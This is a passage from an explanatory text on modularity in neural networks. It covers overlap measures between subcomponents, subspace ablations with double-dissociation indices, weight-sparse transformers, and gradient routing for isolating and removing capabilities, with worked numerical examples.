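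The evidence is a measure of how much two subcomponents, c and c′, overlap at the neurons of an MLP. It multiplies two ratios, each relative to c's own values. The first measures how strongly c and c′ connect to the same neurons, and the second measures how strongly they are active on the same tokens. If c connects to two neurons with weights 2 and 1, and c′ connects only to the second with weight 1, the first ratio is (2 × 0 + 1 × 1)/(2² + 1²) = 0.2. If c′ is active on half of the tokens where c is, at the same strength, the second ratio is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.1.

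Most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between related subcomponents or involved a few that interact with almost everything, and one of the four layers had especially many. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude, and it is calculated without intervening on the network. Two subcomponents with a low score could still affect each other through a later layer, and an interaction with a high score might not affect the output. Testing for interaction would require changing one subcomponent, c, and checking whether the other, c′, still has the same effect.

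Bushnaq and colleagues tested one change to the weights. Six subcomponents in one MLP matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the input that one of these subcomponents responds to and changed its output, so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on all other text.

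The edit worked, but Bushnaq and colleagues also compared it with a demanding baseline, LoRA adapters trained to make the same change while limiting side effects. An adapter trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and elsewhere. One trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the edit near the emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this example because the model had so few subcomponents for emoticons. The experiment directly tests whether components can be changed separately, but only for one relation in a small model.

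### Modules that lie across the neurons

Separate parts might also be groups of directions in activation space. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three kinds of modularity, each less strict than the one before:

- In unit-level modularity, two tasks use different neurons.
- In orthogonal modularity, a rotation of the activations separates the tasks into different groups of coordinates.
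- In linear modularity, the new coordinates may also be stretched and slanted, within a limit.

Slanted coordinates help when two tasks use directions that overlap. Suppose one task depends on a quantity a and the other on a quantity b, and two neurons hold h₁ = a + 0.6b and h₂ = 0.8b. The direction for a is (1, 0) and the direction for b is (0.6, 0.8), so they aren't perpendicular. Setting the first neuron to zero removes a, but also removes its 0.6b. If we instead compute a = h₁ − 0.75h₂ and subtract it from h₁, the neurons hold 0.6b and 0.8b, as they would if a had been zero. This works because there are only two features in two dimensions, and no change of coordinates could separate three.

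Saha and colleagues' test comes from neuropsychology, where a double dissociation means that one injury impairs one ability and spares another, while a second injury does the reverse. They remove each task's group of coordinates in turn and compute

index = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops),

counting negative results as zero. The formula resembles Li and Subramani's specificity gap, but it takes the worst case instead of an average.

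They applied it to recurrent networks with 256 neurons. One group had learned 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Another group received numbers representing moving coloured dots and had to report either the motion or the colour. The networks' activation function was either softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, or tanh, an S-shaped curve.

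| Networks and pair of tasks | Single neurons | Rotation | Slanted coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

The last figure is better than it looks, because an ablation that reduced accuracy on its target task to guessing and left the other task unaffected would score only about 0.37. The networks normally chose correctly about 87% of the time on both motion and colour, and guessing gives 50%. Removing the motion coordinates lowered accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour. Removing the colour coordinates lowered it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion.

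These results come from interventions, so they show that the tasks depend on partly separate sets of directions, even where no set of neurons belongs to one task. The separation is incomplete, because accuracy on both tasks fell to 72% when Saha and colleagues removed the coordinates that belonged to neither. The motion and colour subspaces therefore resemble components a and b in the circuits section's example, which could each change without the other but both depended on a shared component s.

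The method also failed, as one would expect, on the pair of tasks that involve choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay. The best index was 0.05 in the softplus network and zero in the tanh network. The delayed task requires everything the other does, so damaging the comparison they share should impair both.

As in causal abstraction, a flexible map might create the structure it seems to find. Saha and colleagues compared each learned map for motion and colour with 100 random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts. The random maps had an average index of 0.001, against 0.26 for the learned maps in this experiment. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the learned maps' score. A learned map could still include some directions the network doesn't use, as with the parasite features, but the selective loss of accuracy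 is real either way.

Their claims about larger models have weaker support. They trained maps to separate a picture's content from its artistic style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The abstract describes these pairs as dissociating under ablation, but they only looked up each item's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In one image model, pictures in the same style were 16 times as common among neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace. When the method could only sort neurons into groups, the ratio was about 1.

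This shows that the information can be separated, but the network may not use it separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted 77% of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They acknowledge that the image and language models still need behavioural tests, such as checking whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but not judgements of texture.

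### Clusters are not yet modules

In network science, "modularity" usually means that nodes form clusters, with many connections within each cluster and few between clusters. Causal modularity means that components can change independently. A network can have either kind without the other. Suppose two groups of neurons have no connections between them and produce outputs a and b. If the answers to tasks A and B are both computed from a + b, damaging either group harms both tasks. Conversely, as Saha and colleagues point out, a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron without making them less independent.

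Grouping neurons by activity has the same weakness. In the softplus network, 74% of neurons varied mainly during one of the two unrelated tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Earlier researchers took the lack of clusters in tanh networks as a sign that these networks had no modular structure. The subspace ablations suggest that the structure was there but didn't line up with the neurons.

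### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can train a network whose parts have fewer ways to affect each other, instead of searching for separate parts after training. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, so a researcher can trace them one by one.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared a weight-sparse transformer with a dense one that predicted text about equally well. They pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a given simple task. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full network severely impaired performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

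Smaller circuits are less likely to overlap by chance. If each circuit took up 16% of a dense model or 1% of a sparse one, and its parts were chosen at random, two circuits would share on average 16% of their parts in the dense model and 1% in the sparse one. But the parts of a real circuit aren't chosen at random, and a single part that every task needs would make the circuits inseparable. Li and Subramani's test of specificity would therefore be as necessary for sparse models as for dense ones.

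*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. In dense models, according to the paper, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, which recalls Cartwright's carburettor. An explanation of what a weight does makes it easier to predict the effect of changing it, but the prediction still has to be checked on texts other than those that suggested the explanation.

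Sparsity can also make models less capable. The same study describes weight-sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability". Gao and colleagues' comparison can't measure this loss because it uses models that predict text equally well. A fair assessment would include any extra size or training that a sparse model might need to reach the same level.

Gao and colleagues also try to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between its activations and those of the dense model. During training, a combination of layers from the two models must still predict text well. If the translation is good enough, a researcher could find a part in the sparse model and use the bridge to change its counterpart in the dense one. But good prediction on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that such a change would affect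 only one function, since a single direction in the sparse model could correspond to a mixture of functions in the dense one.

### Choosing which weights learn what

Gradient routing goes further and assigns a function to a chosen part of the network. Ordinary training computes how each weight affected the error on an example and adjusts all of them accordingly. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a number that depends on the example:

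change in w = −η × m(x) × (gradient of the error with respect to w),

where η sets the size of the steps and m(x) is 1 if the weight may learn from example x and 0 if it may not. For instance, a developer could let only one block of neurons learn from texts about dangerous chemistry, and later remove that block.

A model with two weights shows why it can help to restrict which weights a training example adjusts. Let the output on chemistry questions be *a* + *b*, with a correct value of 1, and let both weights start at zero. Ordinary training adjusts them equally, so each ends at ½, and removing *a* leaves half of the ability. If chemistry examples adjust only *a*, then *a* ends at 1 and *b* stays at 0, so removing *a* eliminates the ability.

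The result depends on knowing which examples are about chemistry. Suppose half of them have no label and so adjust both weights. Then a learns from all the examples and b only from the unlabeled half, and they end at 2/3 and 1/3. Removing a leaves a third of the ability. If 90% of the examples have labels, b ends at 1/11, and removing a leaves about 9% of the ability.

Routing also doesn't control which parts of the network use what a block has learned. A later component can come to depend on the chemistry block's output for something harmless, such as cookery. Removing the block would then damage cookery as well, even though no cookery text ever adjusted the block's weights. A developer therefore has to measure both abilities after removing the block, and compare the intact network with one trained normally to find out how much the routing reduced performance. If the developer then retrains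 the network to repair its cookery, they have to test its chemistry again, because the remaining weights may have learned some.
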